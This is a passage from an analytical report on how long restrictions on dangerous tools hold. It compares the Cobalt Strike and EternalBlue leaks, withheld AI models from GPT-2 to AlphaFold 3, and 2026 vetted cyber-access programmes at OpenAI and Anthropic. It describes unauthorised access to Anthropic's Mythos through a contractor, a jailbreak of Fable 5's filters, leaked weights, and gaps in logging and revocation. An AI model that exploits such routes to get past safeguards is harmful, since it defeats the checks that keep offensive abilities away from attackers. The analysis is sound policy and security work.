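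### The crackdown on unauthorised copies

By early 2023 criminals were using cracked copies against hospitals. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links the ransomware involved to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in more than 19 countries. Microsoft also estimated that hackers had used cracked copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices in two years.

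On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC to disrupt the criminals' servers. Fortra had bought Cobalt Strike in 2020, and health organisations use Health-ISAC to share warnings about cyberattacks. The order let Microsoft take over the internet addresses of control servers to cut infected computers off from the criminals. The partners did not expect this to end the attacks. Errol Weiss of Health-ISAC told Pallardy, in *Microsoft Teams Up to Take Legal Action Against Cybercriminals*, that anything that slowed the criminals or made them distrust each other was a good thing.

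In the last week of June 2024 the NCA led a police operation against 690 copies running on the networks of 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 of them (86%) were offline. The operation followed more than two and a half years of joint work by police forces and security companies.

In March 2025 Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reported that the number of unauthorised copies seen online had fallen by 80% in two years. The partners had seized more than 200 internet domains. By then they were shutting down servers, on average, within a week of detecting them in the United States and within two weeks worldwide.

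The 80% figure covers only copies that Fortra could see operating online. Criminals may still have any number of copies on their own computers, which a court order cannot delete. Fortra published neither the totals nor its method, and it has an interest in reporting success. Other organisations' counts also show that use has fallen, but by different amounts.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Change |
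|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised copies seen online (Fortra) | Early 2023 | Early 2025 | −80% |
| Share of investigations (Mandiant) | 10% in 2023 | 2% in 2025 | −80% |
| Control servers (Bridewell) | Over 6,000 in 2024 | 3,944 in 2025 | At least −34% |
| Control servers (Spamhaus) | 4,107 in the first half of 2025 | 3,451 in the second half | −16% |
| Share of servers running security tools (Recorded Future) | About two-thirds in 2024 | Just over half in 2025 | Down |

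The two 80% figures match partly by chance, since they cover different years. From 2022 to 2024, which is closer to Fortra's period, Mandiant's share fell from 15% to 5%, a drop of 67%.

The server counts are less reassuring. The *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) from Bridewell, a British security company, gives 3,944 Cobalt Strike servers for 2025 in one passage and more than 6,000 in another. If the higher figure is right, the number may not have fallen at all. Recorded Future found only a "slight decline" in 2025, and Cobalt Strike's share fell partly because the company had begun tracking more tools. Recorded Future also believes that most of the tools it tracks have both legitimate and malicious users, so its count probably includes some licensed testers.

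### How much enforcement explains

Criminals had begun to move away from Cobalt Strike before the court order. Its share of Mandiant's cases fell from 28% in 2021 to 15% in 2022, a drop of 46%, and then to 10%, 5% and 2%, an average drop of 49% a year. The court order and the police operation therefore did not noticeably speed up this decline, though without them use might have levelled off or recovered. Another likely cause is that security products got better at recognising the tool.

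Many users could also switch to Sliver, an open-source tool that does much the same job and that anyone may download. In its *Botnet Threat Update Jul - Dec 2025*, Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks malicious servers, counted 656 fewer Cobalt Strike servers in the second half of 2025 than in the first and 727 more Sliver servers, so the combined total barely changed.

Sliver then overtook Cobalt Strike in the first half of 2026, according to Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2026* (2026). The number of Sliver servers rose by 58%, even though the number of malicious control servers of all kinds fell by 30%. The rise implies about 3,000 Sliver servers and fewer Cobalt Strike servers.

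A criminal who switches from Cobalt Strike to Sliver probably loses little. As with the limits on cold medicines, enforcement made one source scarcer and the excluded group moved to another. Fortra could go to court partly because the criminals' copies of Cobalt Strike were unlicensed. That argument would not work against Sliver, which anyone can use without permission.

Enforcement was also weaker in some countries than in others. The police forces in the 2024 operation came from Europe, North America and Australia. In 2025, by Bridewell's count, China hosted 42% of Cobalt Strike servers, and three Chinese cloud companies together hosted 37% of the world total. A takedown notice works only if the recipient chooses to act or a court can force it to.

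Cobalt Strike has not disappeared. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) ranks it second among malware families by the number of samples submitted for analysis in the first half of 2026. The 52,567 samples contained only 1,250 distinct server configurations, so many were probably the same set-ups repackaged. A forecaster could conclude that the tool was still everywhere or nearly gone, depending on whether they counted samples or Mandiant's investigations.

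Even so, the fall has lasted longer than the effects of many other operations against malicious servers. Recorded Future's *2024 Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2025) describes those effects as often temporary. In May 2025, Microsoft and several police forces disrupted LummaC2, a program for stealing passwords, but its operators moved to other hosting companies and it was still the most common program of its kind that year. The action against Cobalt Strike may have had a longer effect because Fortra kept sending notices after the operations ended, and because criminals had good alternatives and so less reason to rebuild.

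### EternalBlue: about five years, then 28 days

EternalBlue was an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Former officials told reporters in May 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years, close to the median life of the secret flaws in the RAND study.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced that it had NSA hacking tools and published some of them. It published another, EternalBlue, on 14 April 2017. The public still does not know how the group got the tools.

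Microsoft had issued a fix on 14 March, a month before the leak, reportedly after a warning from the NSA. On 12 May attackers released WannaCry, ransomware that used EternalBlue to spread by itself between computers. Within days it had infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and it disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. The US government later blamed North Korea. On 27 June another destructive program, NotPetya, also used EternalBlue and caused damage that US officials put at about $10 billion.

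| Event | Date | Time since the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft issues a fix | 14 March 2017 | 31 days before |
| Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 14 April 2017 | |
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | 28 days |
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | 74 days |

The restriction therefore held for about five years, measured to publication, and mass use followed four weeks later. Combining the two periods would hide the fact that almost all of that time passed before the leak. Defenders need to know the second period because that is how long they will have to prepare once they learn of the leak.

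The time to first unauthorised possession was also shorter than five years, because the Shadow Brokers must have had the file before they published it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group linked to China had been using versions of related NSA tools since March 2016, 13 months before the leak. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt them after observing an NSA attack. If so, each use gave an adversary a chance to learn about the tools, however well the NSA guarded the originals.

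The five years gave the public no protection, because Microsoft did not know there was anything to fix. The useful preparation took place in the 59 days between the fix and WannaCry, and many organisations had still not installed the fix by then. Keeping a dangerous tool from attackers gives defenders time to prepare only if somebody tells them what to repair.

### Comparing the two leaks

| | Cobalt Strike | EternalBlue |
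|---|---|---|
| Who had it legitimately | Vetted customers and users of the trial version | One intelligence agency |
| How it got out | Cracked copies | A theft or leak from the agency |
| Time until outsiders had a steady supply | About 3 years | About 5 years |
| Time from then to mass use | Unclear, at most about 5 years | 28 days |
| What reduced its use | Takedowns, better detection, substitutes | Installing the fix |

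The two cases carry different risks. Each additional copy outside a vendor's control adds to the chance of a leak. As a hypothetical example, if 1,000 customers each had an independent 0.1% chance of leaking a file in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%. Careful vetting may therefore not be enough when there are many holders. When there is only one holder, the risk depends largely on that holder's own security, but the holder may not learn of a breach until the thief publishes the file.

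The gap between the leak and mass use depended on what the tools did. EternalBlue worked against any Windows computer with the unpatched flaw, and WannaCry's makers could automate its spread. Cobalt Strike is useful mainly to someone who has already broken into a network, and people had to run each attack. Publicity probably mattered too. The Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue to everyone at once, while cracked copies of Cobalt Strike spread through criminal markets. If a tool is openly published and takes little skill to use, a forecaster should expect mass use within weeks rather than years.

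Neither gatekeeper could take back its leaked file. Enforcement had some success against unauthorized use of Cobalt Strike because each user needed a control server that investigators could find and a hosting company could shut down. Someone who uses a leaked file entirely on their own computer, as a thief with an AI model's weights might, leaves much less for investigators to find. Defenders could protect themselves against EternalBlue by installing the fix, without having to find the copies.

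## Comparison cases: AI models held back between 2019 and 2025

A software developer can restrict a tool by giving copies only to vetted users, as Cobalt Strike's maker did, or by keeping the tool and letting people use it remotely. AI developers tried both between 2019 and 2025. In the six best-known cases, outsiders got around the restriction after one week to 14 months, each time before the developer opened the model to everyone.

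### GPT-2: a student copy after six months

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage in fluent English. AI researchers usually published their models in full, but OpenAI withheld GPT-2's weights, training data and training code, and released only a much smaller version. It worried that people might use the model to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. Since it could not tell who would misuse it, it gave the full model only to a few research partners.

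In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the academic reaction as largely negative. Many specialists thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity.

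The first version OpenAI released had 124 million parameters, which are the individual numbers in a model's weights. Larger versions followed, with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) dates the release of the full version, with 1.5 billion, to 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

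By August, OpenAI had already spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers, according to Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. In late August, two master's students at Brown University published a full-size copy. They had no previous experience with language models. They adapted code from a similar model and put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, according to Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues in *OpenGPT-2*. Their copy scored about as well as the original on most of the tests they ran.

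OpenAI's restriction on GPT-2 lasted through several replications and ended in practice just over six months after it began, when one group published its replication. OpenAI still finished its staged release to give other developers a complete example, even though other laboratories had released larger models since August.

OpenAI and its partners used the nine months for research. Readers surveyed by Cornell University gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that fine-tuning could make GPT-2 write extremist propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but considered it too unreliable to use alone.

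OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse but admitted that it could not see everything, and Solaiman and colleagues noted that government-backed groups are especially hard to observe. The lack of visible misuse could mean that the restriction worked or that the model was less dangerous than OpenAI had feared. The second explanation seems more likely, because the almost equally convincing 774-million-parameter version had been public since August.

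### GPT-3: a hosted model with a waiting list

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. On 11 June 2020 OpenAI began offering it as a hosted model to approved customers and kept the weights private. Customers had to pass a review before launching a product that used it. OpenAI (2020) said it hosted the model because doing so would bring in money, smaller organisations could not run so large a model themselves, and OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily.

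OpenAI chose to end the waiting list on 18 November 2021, after 525 days. OpenAI (2021) credited better safeguards, including a content filter and models that followed instructions more reliably. Tens of thousands of developers were already using its models, so access had been fairly broad for some time. Even after the change, only developers in supported countries could sign up.

By then outsiders had an alternative. In August 2021, 14 months after GPT-3's launch, the Israeli company AI21 Labs opened a hosted model of about the same size to anyone who registered.

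People who wanted a model they could download waited much longer. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* counts 23 months from GPT-3's publication in May 2020 to Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to replicate it. Meta gave the full weights only to researchers who applied. BLOOM, a model of similar size that anyone could download, followed on 12 July 2022, 25 months after OpenAI opened its hosted service. The study reports 90% confidence that, as late as November 2022, no freely downloadable model was uncontroversially better than GPT-3.

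Cost explains much of the difference from GPT-2. These are the study's estimates for GPT-3 and its replica:

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All computing, including trials and failed runs | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The cost of the final run had fallen to about a seventh in two years, largely because of better chips, but it was still more than 30 times that of the students' copy of GPT-2. EleutherAI, a group of mostly amateur researchers, formed in July 2020 to build a public replica of GPT-3. By early 2022 it had published a model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Rethink Priorities judged that access to computing was the main obstacle to replicating GPT-3, followed by expertise.

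DeepMind, Google's sister company, had a better model than GPT-3 by December 2020, seven months after GPT-3's publication, but did not announce it for another year. People excluded from GPT-3 gained nothing from a replication that stayed inside another company. DeepMind and Google had mainly lacked the knowledge that such large models were worth building. By one study's estimate, anyone else would have taken about six months to discover this without OpenAI's publications, with a range of 1 to 18 months. A developer that wants its restriction to last therefore gives rivals useful information when it announces what its model can do.

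### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion: two restrictions, one summer

DALL-E 2, also from OpenAI, made images from written descriptions. On 6 April 2022 OpenAI opened it only to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users while it worked on filters against sexual, violent and deceptive images. On 18 May, in its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), OpenAI announced that it would admit up to 1,000 more people a week. On 20 July it began inviting a million. It dropped the waiting list on 28 September, after 175 days, when more than 1.5 million people were already using the model.

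The timeline in the current version of OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) puts the first preview in March, but an archived copy of the post puts it in April, which agrees with the May announcement. When collecting dated cases, it is worth checking a developer's later timeline against what it published at the time.

By September a substitute was already available. The London company Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion on 22 August, 138 days after DALL-E 2's preview. Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that the crucial difference from DALL-E was that people could download the whole model and run it on their own computers if they had a good enough graphics card. Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, said the computing used to train the model cost about $600,000.

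OpenAI dropped its waiting list 37 days after Stable Diffusion's release. It credited improved filters, though competition may also have played a part. Ending the waiting list didn't help people who wanted to make images OpenAI prohibited, because the filters remained. Stable Diffusion was much more useful to them.

Stable Diffusion itself began as a restricted model. On 10 August, Stability AI started giving the weights to approved researchers (about 1,000, according to the French AI news site ActuIA) and planned to release them publicly soon afterwards, but someone leaked them first. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* records that 4chan users made pornographic fakes of celebrities with the leaked model, and dates the incident to 17 August. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) puts the leak 12 days after the first hosted access, which matches that date only if hosted testing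 began around 5 August.

The leak made the weights public only about five days before Stability AI released them itself. It mattered more as a warning about giving weights to a large number of researchers than for the harm it caused in those five days.

### LLaMA: seven days

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters. It gave the weights to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, case by case and for noncommercial use. On 3 March, seven days after the announcement, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, and copies spread quickly.

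The source of the leak was almost certainly an approved researcher or someone who got the files from one, but has not been publicly identified. Meta asked websites to remove copies and continued to vet applicants, though the vetting now affected only people who wanted to obtain the model properly.

People wanted LLaMA because it was good for its size. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat the much larger GPT-3 on most tests, and hobbyists soon ran the smallest version on laptops. The leak may therefore have given ordinary users their first downloadable model at least as good as GPT-3, almost 33 months after OpenAI opened its GPT-3 service.

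Without the leak, replication would probably have ended the restriction within months. On 5 May, 70 days after Meta's announcement, the American company MosaicML released a freely usable model that it rated about as good as LLaMA's smallest version and said cost about $200,000 to train. For people who needed only a small model, the leak shortened the restriction from about ten weeks to one. Outsiders would have taken longer to match the larger versions.

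Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, on 18 July 2023 under a licence that allowed most commercial uses. Counting the restriction on LLaMA as ending on that date gives 144 days, about 20 times as long as it actually held.

### AlphaFold 3: mainly a commercial restriction

AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with other molecules, including drugs. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs, described the method in detail in *Nature* on 8 May 2024 but did not release the code or weights with the paper. Scientists could use a free website for noncommercial work, with a daily limit and a restricted choice of molecules. DeepMind had consulted biosecurity experts, but its motive for restricting access seems to have been mainly commercial, because the website's limits fell hardest on drug companies that might compete with Isomorphic.

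*Nature* normally expects authors to share their code, and hundreds of scientists signed a letter protesting that it had published the AlphaFold 3 paper without it. Within days DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months. It published the code on 11 November 2024, 187 days after the paper, and let academics apply for the weights.

Other teams had already built their own versions from the published description. The Chinese company Baidu released one in late August. The American start-up Chai Discovery followed on 9 September, 124 days after the paper, with a website open to commercial users and weights that anyone could download for noncommercial work. On 17 November, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, with code and weights that anyone could use for any purpose. They reported that it was about as accurate as AlphaFold 3.

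The restriction ended on 11 November for university scientists who wanted the original code. Drug companies still could not use DeepMind's weights, but they could use Chai's website from September or run their own copy of Boltz-1 from 17 November, 193 days after the paper was published.

### Staged release in hindsight

| Model | What the developer withheld | Start | First way round | Days | Developer's opening | Days |
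|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Full-size weights | 14 February 2019 | Student replica, August 2019 | About 190 | 5 November 2019 | 264 |
| GPT-3 | Use of the hosted model | 11 June 2020 | Rival hosted model, August 2021 | About 425 | 18 November 2021 | 525 |
| DALL-E 2 | Use of the hosted model | 6 April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, 22 August 2022 | 138 | 28 September 2022 | 175 |
| Stable Diffusion | Weights | 10 August 2022 | Leak, by 17 August 2022 | At most 7 | 22 August 2022 | 12 |
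| LLaMA | Weights | 24 February 2023 | Leak, 3 March 2023 | 7 | Successor, 18 July 2023 | 144 |
| AlphaFold 3 | Code and weights | 8 May 2024 | Baidu's version, late August 2024 | About 115 | 11 November 2024, academics only | 187 |

GPT-2 made staged release look workable. As far as anyone knows, OpenAI kept control of the full-size weights while sharing them with partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large AI models, endorsed staged release and proposed a neutral board to choose who got early access, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

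That success depended on having few partners. OpenAI worked with four research organisations, each of which either negotiated a legal agreement or used the model through a secure interface. Solaiman and colleagues warned in 2019 that each additional partner would make a premature release through hacking or leaks more likely. Stability AI and Meta later gave model weights to far more people and lost control of the weights in about a week.

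A leak that fast can happen even if researchers are not especially careless. If each of about 1,000 holders, the number Stability AI had, has a 0.07% chance of leaking the file in a given week, the chance of a leak that week is about 50%.

Hosting held up better, as no leak of GPT-3's or DALL-E 2's weights became public during their restrictions. It also let OpenAI admit people gradually while it improved the filters. But hosting did not stop other companies from building substitutes. How quickly they did so depended partly on money. Replicating GPT-2 cost about $50,000 and took six months, while replicating GPT-3 cost millions and took almost two years.

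Developers' schedules were good predictors of when they would formally open their models. DeepMind promised to open AlphaFold 3 within six months and met that deadline. In August 2019 OpenAI expected to release the full GPT-2 in a few months, and it did so in November. A forecaster should treat such a promise as a rough upper limit on how long the restriction will last, because in all six cases outsiders had an alternative sooner.

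The restrictions in the six cases lasted from a week to 14 months, with a median of about 125 days. That median can't be used as a half-life for restrictions in general, because these cases became well known for how they ended. Less famous restrictions have lasted longer. Meta gave approved researchers the weights of OPT-175B about ten months before it did the same with LLaMA, and no leak of OPT-175B became widely known, perhaps because so few people had computers that could run it. In March 2024 OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, which imitates a person's voice from a 15-second recording, to a small group of partners, and a year later it had still not released the model to the public. Estimating a rate would require a list of every model that developers withheld in these years, and developers seldom announce the models they decide not to release.

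## Judging the gate: vetted access to AI models in 2026

Developers that hosted their models between 2019 and 2025 kept control of the weights, though competitors soon built substitutes. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic again relied on hosting when they set up vetted access programmes for computer security. A security professional who passes the companies' checks can use AI for work that would also help an attacker, such as finding a flaw in a program and proving that someone could exploit it.

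Both companies now also offer models of similar ability to the public, with safeguards that block much of the hacking work. A vetted customer therefore mainly gains fewer refusals. An outsider who wants the same help can try to get hold of a vetted account or get past the public model's safeguards, and a forecast has to cover both routes.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" may come from someone repairing a product or someone planning to break into it. Filters that stop the attacker also hinder the repairer, so OpenAI decided to check the person as well as the request. According to *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (Willison, 2026), individuals prove their identity with a photo of a government ID,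 which the company Persona processes. A separate invitation-only level offered research teams more permissive models.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), issued on 14 April, announced that the programme would expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. It also added tiers. Customers in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse less security work and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI offered it first to a limited group of security vendors, organisations and researchers. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 organisations that had joined the programme, most of them financial or security companies. The US and British government bodies that evaluate AI models also received GPT-5.4-Cyber.

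OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels of access on 7 May. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, for work such as analysing malware and testing repairs. A small group responsible for critical infrastructure got a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also allows authorised test attacks.

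OpenAI illustrated the difference between its access levels with a request for a program that exploits an already public flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses. For a verified defender, it writes the program but won't run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber will do both. The user in the example offers no proof of permission to attack the site, so safety at the top level depends on how well OpenAI vetted the customer and how closely it monitors use. OpenAI said the GPT-5.5-Cyber preview was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5 and was not intended to be significantly more capable.

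Some requests stay blocked even for verified users, including help with stealing credentials, evading detection, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems. From 1 June, individuals with access to the most permissive models had to turn on phishing-resistant login. Organisations could instead confirm that their own login system was phishing-resistant.

These terms all date from May. OpenAI expected to broaden access as its checks and monitoring improved, and it has since released newer models, so the current levels may differ.

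### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic concluded that AI could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws.

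Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and participants would pay once those ran out.

Glasswing restricts access to gain time. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and wanted the most widely used software repaired first. It also planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model before offering models like Mythos to everyone.

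### Unauthorised use from the first day

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private chat group began using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them was a contractor for Anthropic, and the others benefited from that access and from information about Anthropic's practices leaked from another company. They were still using the model about two weeks later, though apparently not for attacks. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems, but it does not appear to have announced the outcome.

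If a restriction ends at the first unauthorised use, the Mythos restriction lasted less than a day. But nothing in the account suggests that the group obtained the weights, so Anthropic could end the group's access, which Meta could not do for LLaMA's unauthorised users once the model had leaked.

David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. His general point is sound, but the reported route ran through a contractor and a vendor, whom a count of people at partner companies would have missed. Lindner also argued that if a random online group could get in, China must have done so already. That argument is much weaker, because the group had an insider's help, though a foreign intelligence service that had got in would have good reason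 to keep quiet.

### Public release, suspension and return

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. Anthropic also wrote that its own public release would need safeguards that it had not yet built and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had built either.

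One week later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Filters detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation attempts, and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The Decoder reports that more than 95% of sessions are unaffected. Dianne Penn, who manages Anthropic's research products, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it had become more confident in its safeguards.

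In early June Anthropic wanted safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work, but Fable 5's filters gave up much of that precision. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, Penn said the filters were deliberately conservative and would turn away some legitimate security work. Glasswing members could move to Mythos 5, which remained restricted.

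On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became public, the US government issued an export control order barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from all customers, including the American defenders who used Mythos 5.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known flaws, and said that other public models could find them too. Before the release, testers including the US and British governments had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards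 without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic expected someone to find one eventually. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had a strong commercial interest in restoring access to the models.

The controls ended on 30 June and both models returned on 1 July, after 19 days, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Anthropic called the settlement constructive but said the industry needed a consistent way to assess and fix jailbreaks, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

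Estimates of how long a hosted model will stay open or closed should therefore account for governments as well as the company. A government can close access again within hours, for reasons the company may not know in advance.

### Widening since August

On 21 August Anthropic widened access without letting more people give Mythos instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the risk comes from direct access to the model, which lets a user try to steer it towards harm. Business customers on its Enterprise plan could now have Mythos 5 scan their own code, but received only a list of flaws and suggested fixes. Anthropic planned to let security companies build Mythos into their products on similar terms.

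The larger change came on 6 October, when Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had given vetted teams fewer refusals on its weaker models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, each of which includes Mythos. By December the newest model on offer was Mythos 5.2. These are the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

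| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

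Members of Glasswing move to Specialized Access. Anthropic and the US government review new applicants for that tier together (Claims Journal, *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams*, 2026). Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Every tier prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage.

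A stolen account would help an attacker far more in some tiers than in others. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports how Claude Opus 5.5 did on 50 tasks from CyScenarioBench, a test of AI on cyber tasks. Without vetted access, the safeguards blocked every task at the first request. They blocked 46 with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access, where the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards. On tasks of this kind, a stolen Red Team account would therefore give an attacker nearly all of the model's abilities, while a stolen Defense account would give little help, though that tier does help users confirm that a flaw is real. The test was Anthropic's own and the published results cover Opus 5.5, so the figures for Mythos may differ.

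The programme lifts only the cybersecurity safeguards. The biology safeguards stay in place in every tier, even for biologists whose legitimate work triggers them. Vetted access for sensitive biology, where it exists, has to come through separate arrangements such as the IBBIS scheme.

Access has kept widening in small ways. Under an October version of the programme's terms, Anthropic did not yet accept applications from companies that wanted to build Mythos into products for their own customers. By December it was accepting them for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output.

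Several of these events could count as the end of the Mythos restriction:

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after launch |
|---|---|---|
| First reported unauthorised use | 7 April | 0 |
| Public release of a model of the same class, with hacking requests blocked | 9 June | 63 |
| Enterprise customers can get Mythos to scan their code | 21 August | 136 |
| Individual defenders can apply to use Mythos directly | 6 October | 182 |
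| Anyone can use Mythos for hacking without vetting | Not by 5 December | 242 so far |

The model's ordinary writing and coding abilities became public on 9 June, but its hacking abilities are still restricted. Dating the end of the restriction to that day would therefore understate how long attackers have had to do without them. But the release gave outsiders a new route to them. Before then, an outsider needed someone else's access to Mythos. Now anyone with a Fable subscription can also try to get past the filters, so the restriction holds only as long as both the filters and the limits on Mythos access do.

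### A checklist for judging a gate

Five questions help compare vetted access programmes. Unless the table gives another date, the answers for OpenAI come from its April and May terms, and those for Anthropic from its December terms.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How many people can get in, counting contractors? | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams planned | About 200 organisations in June; individuals as well since October |
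| What does the company check? | Identity; stronger verification for the most permissive models | Identity and type of work; for upper tiers, evidence of security work and background checks |
| Does it log use? | Yes, and it may limit customers who want no records kept | Yes, though some organisations are exempt |
| How fast can it revoke access? | It runs the model, so it can close an account as soon as it finds a problem | The same, but intruders kept access for about two weeks in April |
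| Does it profit from widening? | Yes | Yes |

The number of people with access matters more than the number of organisations. If all of the roughly 200 Glasswing organisations filled the 25 places that Specialized Access now allows, about 5,000 people would have the least restricted version of Mythos. Each firm with Red Team Access could add 75 more people. The count should also include the company's own staff, contractors and vendors, because the April group got in that way and no check on customers would have stopped it.

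Identity checks can establish who a person is, but intent is much harder to verify. Anthropic asks individuals for a photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and asks a security firm applying for Red Team Access for evidence such as accreditation or credit for a recently reported flaw. It may turn down organisations that could be forced to hand over access, or that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Many security requirements, however, rest on the applicant's own declaration. The June order exposed a different weakness in the gate, which can exclude people only by characteristics the company has checked. Anthropic did not know its customers' nationality, so it could obey only by shutting everyone out.

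Logs help only if someone reads them. Anthropic requires most members of its programme to let it retain their data, and by default it has people review automated safety warnings. Some organisations are exempt from retention, and they may also be among the most trusted. If one of their accounts were misused, Anthropic would have fewer records to help it notice. OpenAI has warned that it can see less when customers reach its models through another company's platform.

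Revoking access depends almost entirely on detection. In June, Anthropic began withdrawing two models from all their users on the day it received the order, but in April one small group kept using Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do with a copied key before the theft is detected, but they don't hinder a dishonest customer with a valid login. In the Defense tier, the keys that software uses to connect to Claude must expire within seven days, and Anthropic will stop allowing them from 15 December.

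Both companies charge for these models, so each new customer brings in revenue. Axios observed in June that selective access let them keep dangerous abilities from attackers while still charging for them, at a time when both were considering going public. Exclusivity can also be good for business. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", and organisations spent two months lobbying for access.

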